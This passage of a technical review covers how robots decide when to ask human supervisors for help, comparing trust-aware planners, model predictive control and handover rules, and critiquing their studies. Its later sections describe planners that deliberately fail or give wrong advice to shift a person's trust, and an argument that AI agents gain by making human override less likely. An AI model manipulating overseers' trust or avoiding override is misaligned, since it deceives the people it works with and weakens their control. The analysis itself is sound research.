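In this model, a machine's *competence* in a situation is the level of autonomy that scores best on average, given how the person actually responds, so it depends on both the person and the machine. If a supervisor would interrupt half of all hard picks, the shelf robot would earn an average of 0.63 points by attempting one and 1 point by asking. Its competence on hard picks would therefore be low with that supervisor, however often it would have succeeded if left alone. The machine adapts to the supervisor's opinion of it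 but doesn't check whether that opinion is right.

Basich and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the machine eventually settles on the best level of autonomy in every situation. The probabilities of the person's responses must eventually stop changing, every situation must keep recurring, and the person must be willing to permit each level on the way to the best one. The first condition, which is the main difference from a trust model, allows early changes of opinion only if they die out. If each failure instead makes the person more likely to interrupt for a while, the feedback profile averages over good and bad periods, and the machine can't respond to a loss of trust by asking more often until it passes.

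The tests were simulations. In one, a robot delivered packages across a campus with road crossings and doors, and had to learn from feedback which doors it could open. The table gives the percentage of its actions at each level when it repeated a single delivery:

| Delivery | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5 | 45.8 | 0 | 41.7 |
| 25th | 25.0 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 12.5 |
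| 100th | 18.2 | 0 | 0 | 81.8 |
| 150th | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 87.5 |

By the 150th delivery, after about 275 pieces of feedback, the robot had found the best level in nearly all the situations it could still encounter on its route. With random destinations, it needed about 375 pieces. A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane needed fewer than 60 to find the best level in about 90 per cent of situations.

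Real supervisors could make learning slower. The shelf robot would have to learn whether one person's reliance on hard picks is above or below 80 per cent. After 30 hard attempts, its estimate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it could identify a very cautious or very permissive supervisor but could not confidently tell which side of 80 per cent most people fall on. Starting from a pooled model and adjusting it to the individual would probably work better than using only a pooled model or only the individual's data.

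Another obstacle is that a supervisor's correct feedback can look inconsistent to the robot. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and cannot tell the two kinds apart. If the supervisor approves only the push doors, the approvals will look random to the robot. It will then settle on a low level of autonomy for all doors, though it could have opened the push doors alone.

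### Different supervisors and new ways to raise autonomy

A fixed feedback profile also fails when supervisors take turns. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a robot whose remote operator is equally likely to be an expert, who can steer it across ice, or an apprentice, who can't. The original system treats them as one person who succeeds about half the time, so it always avoids the ice. The extended system includes the operator's identity and condition in its state, and crosses the ice when the expert is available.

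The extension assumes that the machine can observe the operator's condition, such as whether they are busy. This is reasonable for a staff rota or a network connection. But trust would have to be modelled as a hidden state, and Mahmud and colleagues do not model hidden states.

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) studies human cyber-physical systems (HCPS), in which people and computers jointly control physical equipment. Its method runs a psychological simulation of a human operator, records the simulated behaviour, and builds from it a finite-state model that the automation can use to predict the person. This avoids hundreds of interactions with a real supervisor, but the predictions can be no better than the simulated operator.

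The question of who may change the level of autonomy also arises for software agents. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a separate level for each of an agent's skills. An agent can move up only with evidence that it performs the skill well and a recorded human authorisation, but a drop in quality moves it down automatically. Gated exploration also requires permission to move up. At the top level of a competence-aware system, nobody is watching, so no interruption can reveal that performance has declined. Automatic demotion addresses this weakness, but only if something other than the supervisor measures quality.

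*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines levels of autonomy by the user's role. When the user is an approver, the agent asks only when it fails, faces a high risk or needs permission for an important action. The paper lists as open questions how an agent should know when to consult the user and how to stop approvals from becoming meaningless. Meaningless approvals would mislead a planner that learns from feedback, which would count each one as evidence that it could do more alone.

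### Asking only when help will be useful

In the shelf task, every request earns 1 point, so the robot never has to consider whether the person can help. Outside the laboratory, help may be slow or wrong, and it comes in several forms. Hagenow and Shah (2025) compare forms such as full remote control, partial control and a choice between options in *REALM*. Their robot estimates how much each form would reduce its uncertainty and weighs that against the effort required. A robot that is unsure which of two objects to pick up could ask a quick question instead of handing over full control.

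Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy for a robot that explores unknown terrain. They also formulated the problem as a POMDP, but the robot uses a neural network to summarise the recent past instead of calculating an explicit belief. They trained the same network to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make if a person steps in. The training data came from 134 simulated missions and included interventions by simulated novices and experts modelled on the 27 participants in the tunnel study described earlier.

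Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while checking the objects it had detected. Each did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot stopped moving or found no new ground, and one with the learned policy.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
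| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the team explored the most ground, with fewer alerts and the lowest workload. Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The robot improved the team's results without a model of trust in its planner.

The same paper also tested in simulation whether planning ahead helps. It compared the full policy with two alternatives. One was a simple rule that used the two predictions, asking for help whenever the robot's expected progress was low alone but not with help. The other planned ahead but was not trained on the two predictions. With simulated novices, the full policy explored 217 m² on average, the simple rule 205 m², and the version not trained on the predictions 199 m². With simulated experts, the figures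 were 232, 219 and 220 m². Planning ahead helped when combined with good predictions of what the robot and the person would each achieve, but without them it had little or no advantage over the simple rule.

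## Asking for help by model predictive control

Value iteration computes the best action for every belief before the robot starts work, whereas *model predictive control* (MPC) makes a new plan at each step, when a decision is due.

Mangalindan and Srivastava used MPC for the version of the shelf task in which the supervisor also tracks a moving ball. Each trial pairs one pick with one round of tracking. The supervisor must keep the cursor inside the ball for a total of five seconds, and their score is five seconds divided by the time they needed. A score of at least 75 per cent earns 0.5 points if the ball moves at normal speed and 0.25 if it moves slowly. A lower score earns nothing. The picks earn the same points as before.

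On every trial the robot goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the supervisor's present trust and engagement.
2. Take a possible plan for the next five trials, which consists of a probability of attempting the pick on each one.
3. Predict how trust and engagement would change under that plan, using average effects in place of random events, and add up the expected points.
4. Search for the plan with the highest total.
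5. Attempt the present pick with the first probability in that plan, and otherwise ask for help.
6. Discard the rest of the plan, observe what happens, and start again.

### Estimating trust and engagement

Supervisors at work may not rate their trust after every trial, so in the later test the robot had to infer it from behaviour. It used a *particle filter*, which represents a belief as a large set of particles, each one a possible pair of values for trust and engagement. After a trial, the filter weights each particle by the probability of the person's choice and tracking score given that particle's values, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. It then updates every particle using the fitted equations and some random noise. The standard filter for linear models was unsuitable because it requires measurements that vary smoothly with the state, and a supervisor can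 only rely or interrupt.

Suppose half the particles have trust at 5 and half at 8, all with engagement at 8, and the robot attempts a hard pick. The fitted reliance probabilities are 0.82 for trust at 5 and 0.89 for trust at 8. If the supervisor interrupts, the share of particles at 5 rises from 50 to 63 per cent, and average trust falls from 6.5 to 6.1. If the supervisor relies, average trust rises by less than 0.1. In this model, the supervisor's choices are therefore weak evidence of trust. Most of the movement in the estimate comes from the fitted effects of successes, failures and requests, so the estimate largely reflects the robot's own record.

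The estimate of engagement depends much more on what the person does. The fitted measurement noise is about 2 percentage points of tracking score, while engagement varies by the equivalent of about 12 points. The filter therefore moves its estimate about 97 per cent of the way to each new score. In practice, an engagement of 5 means that the person scored about 50 per cent on the last trial, taking ten seconds to accumulate five seconds inside the ball.

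### Planning with expected effects

For each trial *k* from the present trial *t* to *t* + 4, the planner chooses *q*<sub>k</sub>, the probability of attempting the pick. It solves

$$\max_{q_t,\ldots,q_{t+4}} \; \sum_{k=t}^{t+4} \left[ \bar R_{\text{pick}}(\bar T_k, \bar G_k, q_k) + \bar R_{\text{track}}(\bar G_k, q_k) \right], \qquad 0 \le q_k \le 1.$$

The two terms are the expected points from the pick and from tracking, and the bars mark expected values. The expected points from a pick are

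$$\bar R_{\text{pick}} = q\,r\,(7p - 4) + (1 - q),$$

where *r* is the reliance probability and *p* the robot's success rate. The planner knows the difficulty of the present pick and the speed of the ball. For later trials it averages over the possibilities.

Trust and engagement change at random, because the robot may succeed, fail or be stopped. *Certainty equivalence* means planning as if uncertain quantities will take their expected values. Mangalindan and Srivastava replace the random equations by

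$$\bar T_{k+1} = 0.92\,\bar T_k + q_k\,b_{\text{attempt}} + (1 - q_k)\,b_{\text{ask}},$$

$$\bar G_{k+1} = 0.19\,\bar G_k + q_k\,d_{\text{attempt}} + (1 - q_k)\,d_{\text{ask}}.$$

The effect of an attempt on trust is an average over the three things that can happen:

$$b_{\text{attempt}} = r\left[p\,b_{\text{success}} + (1 - p)\,b_{\text{failure}}\right] + (1 - r)\,b_{\text{interruption}}.$$

For a hard pick with trust at 7 and engagement at 8, the reliance probability is 0.87. An attempt has a 65 per cent chance of success, a 22 per cent chance of failure and a 13 per cent chance of interruption, which would leave trust at about 7.2, 6.0 and 6.3 respectively. The planner replaces these three values with their probability-weighted average, 6.84, and continues from there.

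A help request would leave trust at 6.96, which is 0.12 higher. That difference is worth less than 0.01 points over the remaining four trials, because a small change in trust barely changes the reliance probability and affects only hard picks. Even with no limit on how far it looks ahead, the planner would gain only about 0.02 points.

The averaging is less accurate for the tracking reward, which jumps from zero to its full value at a threshold score of 75 per cent. With the ball at normal speed and engagement at 8, the expected score is 80 per cent if the robot attempts the pick and 82 per cent if it asks. Both are above the threshold, so a planner that uses only the expected score assigns 0.5 points to either action. In the data, people reached the threshold in only 78 per cent of normal-speed rounds, and a slightly higher average score would have meant reaching it in a few more.

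### The resulting policy

The robot always attempts easy picks. On hard picks it asks for help whenever engagement is below 5. At higher engagement it asks only if trust is below a threshold, and the threshold falls as engagement rises. Mangalindan and Srivastava reason that someone with a low tracking score is probably watching the robot, and that a request lets them finish tracking before they help.

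The one-step rule gives nearly the same policy. Putting its break-even reliance probability for hard picks, 0.8, into the fitted logistic function gives

$$0.20 \times \text{trust} + 0.40 \times \text{engagement} - 2.7 = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39,$$

so the break-even line is 0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement = 4.09. Each extra point of engagement lowers the trust needed by two points:

| Engagement | Trust needed to attempt a hard pick |
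|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 10.4 (above the top of the scale) |

Below an engagement of about 5.2, no level of trust is high enough, which explains the cut-off near 5. As in the POMDP study, a designer could get almost the same behaviour without planning ahead.

The robot should also rarely meet the cut-off. When it mostly attempts picks, the fitted equation predicts that engagement will settle at an average of about 8.1 at normal ball speed and 8.9 at slow speed, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Engagement would fall below 5 on about 0.3 per cent of trials, or once in ten blocks of 30 trials. Real scores may drop that low more often than a bell curve implies, since participants always scored below 75 per cent on trials when they interrupted the robot.

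With the ball at normal speed, the policy's trust threshold is lower after a failure or an interruption than after a good experience, so the robot asks for help less readily. This doesn't fit Mangalindan and Srivastava's explanation. They say the robot asks for help after a failure because interruptions are then more likely, but that would call for a higher threshold.

The tracking reward is a better explanation. At an engagement of 5.5, the expected score after a bad experience is 76 per cent if the robot attempts the pick and 74 per cent if it asks, so asking loses half a point in the planner's calculation. After a good experience, both scores are above 75 per cent and there is no penalty. The difference comes from a coefficient for requests after bad experiences with a normal-speed ball. At the experiment's rates of requests and failures, only about 11 trials would have been of this kind,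 too few to establish a difference of 2 percentage points.

### The test with five people

Five new participants each supervised 15 easy and 15 hard picks under the MPC policy and the same number under a baseline, in random order. The baseline accounted for pick difficulty and ball speed but ignored trust and engagement, and it always attempted the pick. The median score was 65.75 with MPC and 57 with the baseline. Participants interrupted the MPC robot 16 times and the baseline robot 23 times.

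Five people are too few to show that the MPC policy is better than the baseline. The median scores differ by 8.75 points, and one hard pick that fails instead of succeeding lowers a score by 7. With the robot's success rates and the baseline's interruption rate, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points in one person's score and about 6 in the median of five such scores. Mangalindan and Srivastava report that MPC did better for most participants. But if the two policies were equally good, one of them would still do better for at least three of the five participants, and MPC would do better for at least four nearly 20% of the time.

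The drop in interruptions is hard to interpret too, because a robot that asks for help more often makes fewer attempts that people could interrupt. If the robot asked for help on a random three in ten hard picks, 23 interruptions would fall to about 16. The test does show that the robot could run the filter and the planner while people worked.

A robot that asked on every hard pick would have been a useful comparison. Its score can be estimated from the success rates and from the share of tracking rounds that people passed in the first experiment, which was 78 per cent at normal speed and 90 per cent with a slow ball:

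| Policy | Easy picks | Hard picks | Tracking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on every hard pick | 41 | 15 | 9 | 65 |
| Always attempt, with 70% reliance on hard picks | 41 | 13 | 9 | 63 |
| Always attempt, with no interruptions | 41 | 19 | 9 | 69 |

The second row uses the reliance rate in the baseline condition, assuming nearly all 23 interruptions were on hard picks. Always asking would have earned about 65 points, almost the same as the MPC median, without estimating trust or engagement. The baseline's median of 57 is 6 points below its expected score, a gap smaller than the points lost from one extra failure.

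The fitted model predicts only a small advantage. If the robot always attempts, trust settles near 7 and engagement near 8.5. Around those values, a robot following the break-even line would ask for help on about one hard pick in nine and gain about 0.1 points per block. If supervisors allowed only 70 per cent of hard attempts, asking every time would gain about 2 points. Most of the 8.75-point advantage is therefore probably luck, unless the model is badly wrong about how people respond.

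### How MPC compares with POMDP planning

MPC's main advantage is that it can treat trust and engagement as continuous. *When To Seek Help*, the POMDP study, notes that the data and computation POMDPs need often limit them to two levels of trust, and suggests MPC as a way around this limit.

Planning over five trials takes much less computation with certainty equivalence. An attempt can end in three ways and a request in one, so each trial has four possible combinations of action and outcome. Each later trial can also have either of two difficulty levels and either of two ball speeds, giving 4 × 16<sup>4</sup>, or about 262,000, possible sequences before counting random variation in trust. A certainty-equivalent planner chooses only five numbers and follows one average path for each plan it considers.

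However, model predictive control gives no value to learning about the person. Suppose engagement is 8, where the break-even level of trust is 4.4. A robot that assigns all its probability to a trust level of 4 will ask for help on a hard pick. A robot that assigns equal probability to levels 1 and 7 will also ask, because its average estimate is 4 too. But the second robot might do better to attempt a few hard picks, learn whether the supervisor's trust is low or high, and then act accordingly. A POMDP planner counts that benefit because it plans over beliefs, and each possible response from the supervisor leads to a different belief.

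Route planning has the same problem. In *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026), a planner recommends routes to travellers whose likelihood of complying is unknown. Recommending the route that someone would have taken anyway gives no information about their compliance, so the planner has to recommend a different route to some travellers, just as the shelf robot has to attempt hard picks to learn whether its supervisor will allow them.

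Ignoring this benefit loses little in the shelf task. At an engagement of 8, a supervisor with trust at 7 relies on the robot in 87 per cent of hard attempts and one with trust at 1 in 67 per cent, so the robot would need many attempts to tell them apart. Even if it could tell them apart, each attempt with the more trusting supervisor would be worth only 0.09 points more than a request. The loss would be greater in a task where requests carried a large penalty and supervisors differed more.

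The robot also doesn't keep asking forever, because its estimate of the supervisor's trust recovers even without evidence from hard picks. If the estimate starts at 3, and easy successes alternate with requests on hard picks, the fitted equation raises it to 3.5, 3.8, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.8. With engagement at 8, the robot then attempts the next hard pick. It would attempt it at about the same point even if the supervisor's trust had not recovered, since people with low trust also allow nearly all easy picks.

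### Flip-Team: a handover rule with an override propensity

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, also plan when control should pass between a person and a machine, but they represent the person by a single number. This number, the *override propensity*, is the likelihood that the person takes over when the machine has not offered to hand over. In the rest of this section, *p* stands for the override propensity, not the robot's success rate. Trust, workload and task importance may all influence *p*, but their framework, Flip-Team, does not model them separately.

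When the machine is in control, there are three options. It can stay in control, the person can override it, or both can agree on a handover. Let *D* be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control instead of the person. Let *H* be the person's cost of switching, such as the effort of turning their attention to the task, and *A* the machine's cost of switching. Compared with leaving the machine in control, the expected costs are:

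- An override costs *H* and saves *D* with probability *p*, so the net cost is *H* − *pD*.
- An agreed handover costs both *H* and *A* and saves *D* for certain, so the net cost is *H* + *A* − *D*.

An override beats leaving the machine in control if *pD* is at least *H*. It beats an agreed handover if (1 − *p*)*D* is at most *A*. Both conditions hold when

$$\frac{H}{p} \le D \le \frac{A}{1 - p}.$$

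Some value of *D* can satisfy this only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one. Multiplying out gives *H*(1 − *p*) ≤ *Ap*, and therefore

$$p \ge \frac{H}{H + A}.$$

With *H* = 0.3 and *A* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The table shows the net costs for *D* = 0.45 with a propensity above the threshold and one below it:

| Option | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine stays in control | 0 | 0 |
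| Person overrides | −0.015 | 0.12 |
| Agreed handover | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At *p* = 0.7, an override is slightly better than the alternatives. At *p* = 0.4, the machine should stay in control, but the published rule leads to a handover, which is worse by 0.05. The error comes from the proof in a companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), which omits the comparison between an agreed handover and leaving the machine in control. An agreed handover is worthwhile only if *D* exceeds *H* + *A*, here 0.5. Below the threshold propensity, the published rule starts handing over too early, when *D* exceeds *A*/(1 − *p*), here 0.33. This error does not occur above the threshold.

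The framework is *linear-quadratic*: the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the control input, and penalties grow with the square of the distance from the target. In a system with one variable, the squared distance appears in every penalty and cancels out of the comparisons, so the rule is the same at any distance from the target. This keeps the calculation simple, but it also assumes that the penalty for a person taking over quadruples when the error doubles, which probably isn't true of the effort of looking up and taking the controls.

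### What the override propensity measures

The two papers define *p* differently. In the companion paper, it is the probability that an override succeeds once the person has decided to attempt it, which a slow interface may reduce below 1. The formula fits this definition because the person incurs the full cost *H* whether or not the override succeeds.

This doesn't suit a *p* that measures propensity to act. Someone who never reaches for the controls makes no effort, so the expected cost of switching would be *pH* and the net cost of an override would be *pH* − *pD*. An override would then be better than leaving the machine in control whenever *D* exceeds *H*, regardless of *p*, and the threshold *H*/(*H* + *A*) would disappear.

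Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating *p* as the share of occasions on which the person overrode the machine when it was in control and had not offered a handover. Their running version moves the estimate part of the way towards 1 after each override and towards 0 otherwise. Both versions measure how often a person interrupts, whether or not there is a reason to. A supervisor who watches a reliable machine closely and never needs to step in would get an estimate near zero. Under the proposed guidelines, the designer would then alert that supervisor or make switching easier. Counting only the occasions when an override would have helped would measure readiness to act much better, though somebody would have to identify those occasions.

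### The Flip-Team simulations

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Both the "human" and the machine were control programs. The human program corrected errors quickly at a high cost, and the machine program corrected them more slowly at a lower cost. The switching costs were 0.3 and 0.2, as in the example above. The researchers set *p* by hand to 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next thirteen and 0.4 for the last eight.

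| Strategy | Total cost | Average switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Switch when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Over 1,000 starting positions, Flip-Team's average cost was 6 per cent lower than that of constant human control and 11 per cent lower than that of constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which do not match these costs. The simple rule based on error did worst, perhaps because it ignored switching costs and what would happen after the switch.

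The description of the policy also conflicts with the theorem. In the description, the human program overrides the machine from the start, when *p* is 0.3, but under the theorem an override can be best only when *p* is at least 0.6. At such a low propensity, a large advantage for human control should lead to an agreed handover.

In the companion paper, Banik and Hovakimyan varied *p* in a simpler system with a threshold of 0.636. Overrides became worthwhile once *p* reached about 0.68, and at 0.9 they were the best choice in 32 of 40 steps. In a second example, a car keeping to its lane, the worst-case cost was 19 per cent lower than under constant machine control but only about 1 per cent lower than under constant human control. The car's switching costs give a threshold of 0.67, but Banik and Hovakimyan set *p* to 0.6. By their theorem, an override could never be the best option at that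 value, so the example does not test the override rule.

No people took part in these simulations, and Banik and Hovakimyan leave calibrating *p* on real operators to future work. A calibrated *p* would probably depend on the situation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines moments when a car with driver assistance was closing on the vehicle ahead. It measures looming, which is how quickly the vehicle ahead expands in the driver's view. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming beyond a reference level, the odds that the assistance disengaged in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20 per cent. An extra 0.05 would multiply the odds by about 2.5, so a fixed *p* for a whole phase of a drive would miss much of this variation.

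### Other controllers that model the person

Few recent controllers both use a fitted model of reliance and have been tested on people. Williams and colleagues fitted trust models to data from people supervising search robots, but left the controller to future work. Mangalindan and colleagues also left the controller to future work in the medicine-delivery study.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, tested an MPC controller with 20 people, but it models what the person wants, not whether they will let the robot carry on. Participants steered a robot arm to pick objects from a container. The controller inferred the intended object from their gaze and the arm's motion, and balanced following the joystick against moving towards the likely object. The weight on the joystick was the *entropy* of the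 controller's estimate of the intended object, a measure of uncertainty scaled from 0 to 1. With six equally likely objects, the weight is 1. If one object has a probability of 90 per cent and the other five have 2 per cent each, the weight is 0.27.

People averaged 4.4 seconds per object with this controller, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two earlier MPC methods, and used the joystick at least 60 per cent less. A wrong guess made with high confidence could be harder to correct, because the joystick has the least weight when confidence is high. A reliance model would add an estimate of how likely the person is to resist the robot's motion at that point.

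Fitted models of compliance are more common where a system gives advice or changes a setting. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) uses decision trees to learn from past trips how likely a driver is to follow a recommended route. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for managing energy in buildings, includes a logistic model that uses indoor temperature to predict when occupants override their thermostat, with separate versions for different types of occupant.

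Other controllers rely on an assumed link between trust and behaviour. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) sets the probability that a worker follows advice, such as to rest in the shade, equal to their trust. This assumption would have fitted the shelf task badly, because in the model by Mangalindan and Srivastava, a supervisor with trust at 3 out of 10 and engagement at 8 still lets 75 per cent of hard attempts go ahead.

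Effort can also build up over time, which the shelf-task models leave out. In *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025), each treatment a patient follows adds to a running burden, which fades from day to day. The chance of following the next one is *e*<sup>−*λx*</sup>, where *x* is the burden and *λ* depends on the treatment. With an invented *λ* of 0.5, the chance is 100 per cent at no burden, 61 per cent at a burden of 1 and 37 per cent at 2. Requests for help might wear supervisors down in the same way. The shelf robot's model predicts the same willing response to the tenth request in a row as to the first, so its planner gains nothing by spacing requests out.

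## Planners that influence the person's trust and choices

A planner that can predict how its actions will change a supervisor's trust can also choose actions because of that change. The argument that it will do so has three premises:

1. Whether the supervisor relies on the machine depends on a state, such as trust, that the machine's actions can change.
2. The machine's reward depends on whether the supervisor relies on it.
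3. The machine plans several steps ahead.

If all three conditions hold, the planner will sometimes choose an action for its effect on the supervisor, even though another action would give slightly more immediate reward. This follows from maximising expected total reward, even if no designer intended it.

The first premise affects the plan only if the planner's model includes it. A competence-aware system is designed on the assumption that a person's responses eventually settle, so its model gives no reason to change them. The second premise holds in the shelf task, where an interrupted pick earns no reward, but it would fail for a machine that earned the same reward whoever did the work. The third fails for the one-step rule. Even if all three hold, influencing the person has to gain more reward than it loses. In the shelf task it rarely did, because high trust added little to the value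 of a hard pick.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a general version of the argument for AI systems. If an agent is certain of its goal and people can override it, then for almost any goal, it can expect to achieve more when an override is less likely. The agent could make an override less likely by complying with people, becoming indispensable or influencing them, and Clark's argument doesn't determine which it would choose. A goal of protecting human welfare would rule out harming people but not influencing the few who can override the agent.

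One argument for influencing a person's trust is that it can correct mistaken trust, and so reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Whether a planner uses influence this way depends on which outcomes its reward function includes.

### Starting with low-risk objects

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that influences trust and tested it with people. A robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When it reaches for an object, the person can let it carry on or pick up the object themselves. The team earns these points:

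| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers fitted their model to 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 after each object. The model combines the two families described earlier. Trust determines the person's belief *b* that the robot will succeed with a particular object, and the expected points then determine the probability of relying:

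$$P(\text{rely}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}}, \qquad v = b\,R_{\text{success}} + (1 - b)\,R_{\text{failure}}.$$

Suppose a person at first gives the robot a 75 per cent chance of success with any object. For the glass, *v* is 0 and the reliance probability is 50 per cent. If successes with the bottles raise the person's belief to 90 per cent, *v* rises to 1.8 and the reliance probability to 86 per cent. For a bottle, the same change in belief raises the reliance probability only from 68 to 71 per cent. A robot that always succeeds therefore gains about 1.1 points by leaving the glass until last, and loses at most 0.1 points by starting with the bottles.

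Oddly, the formula predicts that even someone certain of success would let the robot take a bottle only 73 per cent of the time, because a bottle is worth just one point. The evidence that trust matters here is also weak. Adding trust to the model improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, only from −156.40 to −153.37, and required three more weights.

Chen and colleagues treated trust as the hidden state in a POMDP and computed a policy that cleared the bottles first and the glass last. They compared it with a baseline whose model had a fixed intervention rate for each object. The baseline took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. In the online test, 101 people worked with the trust-aware robot and 100 with the baseline. Another 20 people worked with a real robot, ten under each policy.

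The trust-aware robot earned significantly more points in both tests (*p* = 0.006 online and 0.004 with the real robot). Online, people intervened 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass. With the real robot, nobody stopped it from taking the can, and there were 71 per cent fewer interventions on the glass, which matches a drop from seven people to two.

But the baseline was easy to beat. In its model, the order of the objects matters only because a point earned one step later counts as 0.99 of a point, so moving the glass from first to last would have reduced the glass's value by less than 4 per cent. This slight preference led the robot to clear the glass first, which was the order most likely to alarm a newcomer. A robot that cleared the objects in random order would have been a fairer comparison, and one that always started with the bottles would have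 shown whether estimating trust adds anything.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two policies. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than late ones, and that people who let the baseline robot start with the glass therefore gained a lot of trust right away.

The robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention lost points and any rise in people's trust made it more accurate. Doing the tasks in the same order could mislead people about a robot that handles bottles well and glasses badly. In the model, each person has a single level of trust in the robot, so a success with a bottle also makes them more willing to let it take the glass.

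### When people trust the robot too much

Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that breaks the glass nine times in ten. The team loses 7.8 points on average when the person lets the robot try, so it scores higher if the person intervenes. The planner has the robot try the glass first, because people trust the robot least at the start.

The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. Under the new policy, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person intervenes, trust is probably low already, and the robot doesn't need to fail deliberately. If the person doesn't intervene, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass, by which time the person is more likely to intervene.

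A policy that maximised trust did worse, averaging −1.65 points against −1.36 over 10,000 simulated runs. It also started with the glass, because people who intervene early do not see the robot fail, and because a failure lowers trust less when trust is still low. But its objective did not reward making people more cautious. The 0.29-point gap is equivalent to about four fewer people in every hundred letting the robot try the glass.

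Deliberate failure was the best policy partly because the robot had so few options. If it could have asked the person to take the glass, and doing so earned 0 points as an intervention does, it would have avoided the loss without giving up as much as 0.9 points on bottles. Failing on purpose also corrects one mistaken belief by creating another, that the robot may not handle bottles well. The tests with participants did not include deliberate failures, so no one has shown how people would react to them.

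### Lowering trust to exploit it

A planner can also learn to lower trust if its model of the person makes distrust useful. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and recommends whether its human partner should put on protective gear before entering. Putting on the gear takes time, but going in without it risks injury. The probability that the person follows the advice equals their trust. The simulation compares two models of what people do when they don't follow it. In the *disuse* model they use their own judgement, and in the *reverse-psychology* model they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

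Under the reverse psychology model, a robot can influence a person with trust at 0.2 as easily as one with trust at 0.8. When trust is 0.2, the robot recommends the opposite of the action it has calculated to be best, and the person takes the best action 80 per cent of the time. Trust of 0.5 is the least useful to the robot, because its advice then has no effect on average.

Trust in the simulation is *α*/(*α* + *β*), where each correct recommendation adds 10 to *α* and each wrong one adds 20 to *β*. If both start at 50, a correct recommendation raises trust from 0.50 to 0.55, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.42. Wrong advice moves a neutral person further from 0.5 than correct advice does, so the planner gives wrong advice. Under the disuse model, the planner does not do this, because a distrustful person ignores the robot and loses the benefit of its more accurate scan.

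To prevent this, Guo, Shi and Yang add a bonus whenever the robot's action raises trust. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site, 1.4 at the eighth and almost nothing at the last. In the simulation, trust rises only when a recommendation proves correct, so the robot can get the bonus only by making correct recommendations.

With trust at 0.67 to begin with, the bonus made almost no difference to mission points. It mattered more with trust at 0.33. These are the average results for a robot with an accurate scanner, with final trust in brackets:

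| Robot assumes that a distrustful person | What the person does | Mission reward only | With the trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| Does the opposite | Uses own judgement | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
| Uses own judgement | Uses own judgement | −711 (0.48) | −713 (0.48) |
| Uses own judgement | Does the opposite | −878 (0.48) | −877 (0.48) |

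The bonus lowers the mission score by 65 points if the robot is right about reverse psychology and raises it by 46 if the robot is wrong. But a designer who cares only about mission points would never combine the bonus with the assumption of reverse psychology. If the chance that people do the opposite is below about 47 per cent, it is better to assume that they use their own judgement. Above that, the manipulative robot without the bonus earns the most. The bonus can therefore be justified only by benefits outside the mission, such as people being willing to work with the robot again.

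Guo, Shi and Yang cite research on reverse psychology between people, but no data showing that people treat robots this way. The simplest protection is to leave that assumption out of the model until there is evidence for it.

### Showing confidence only when it helps

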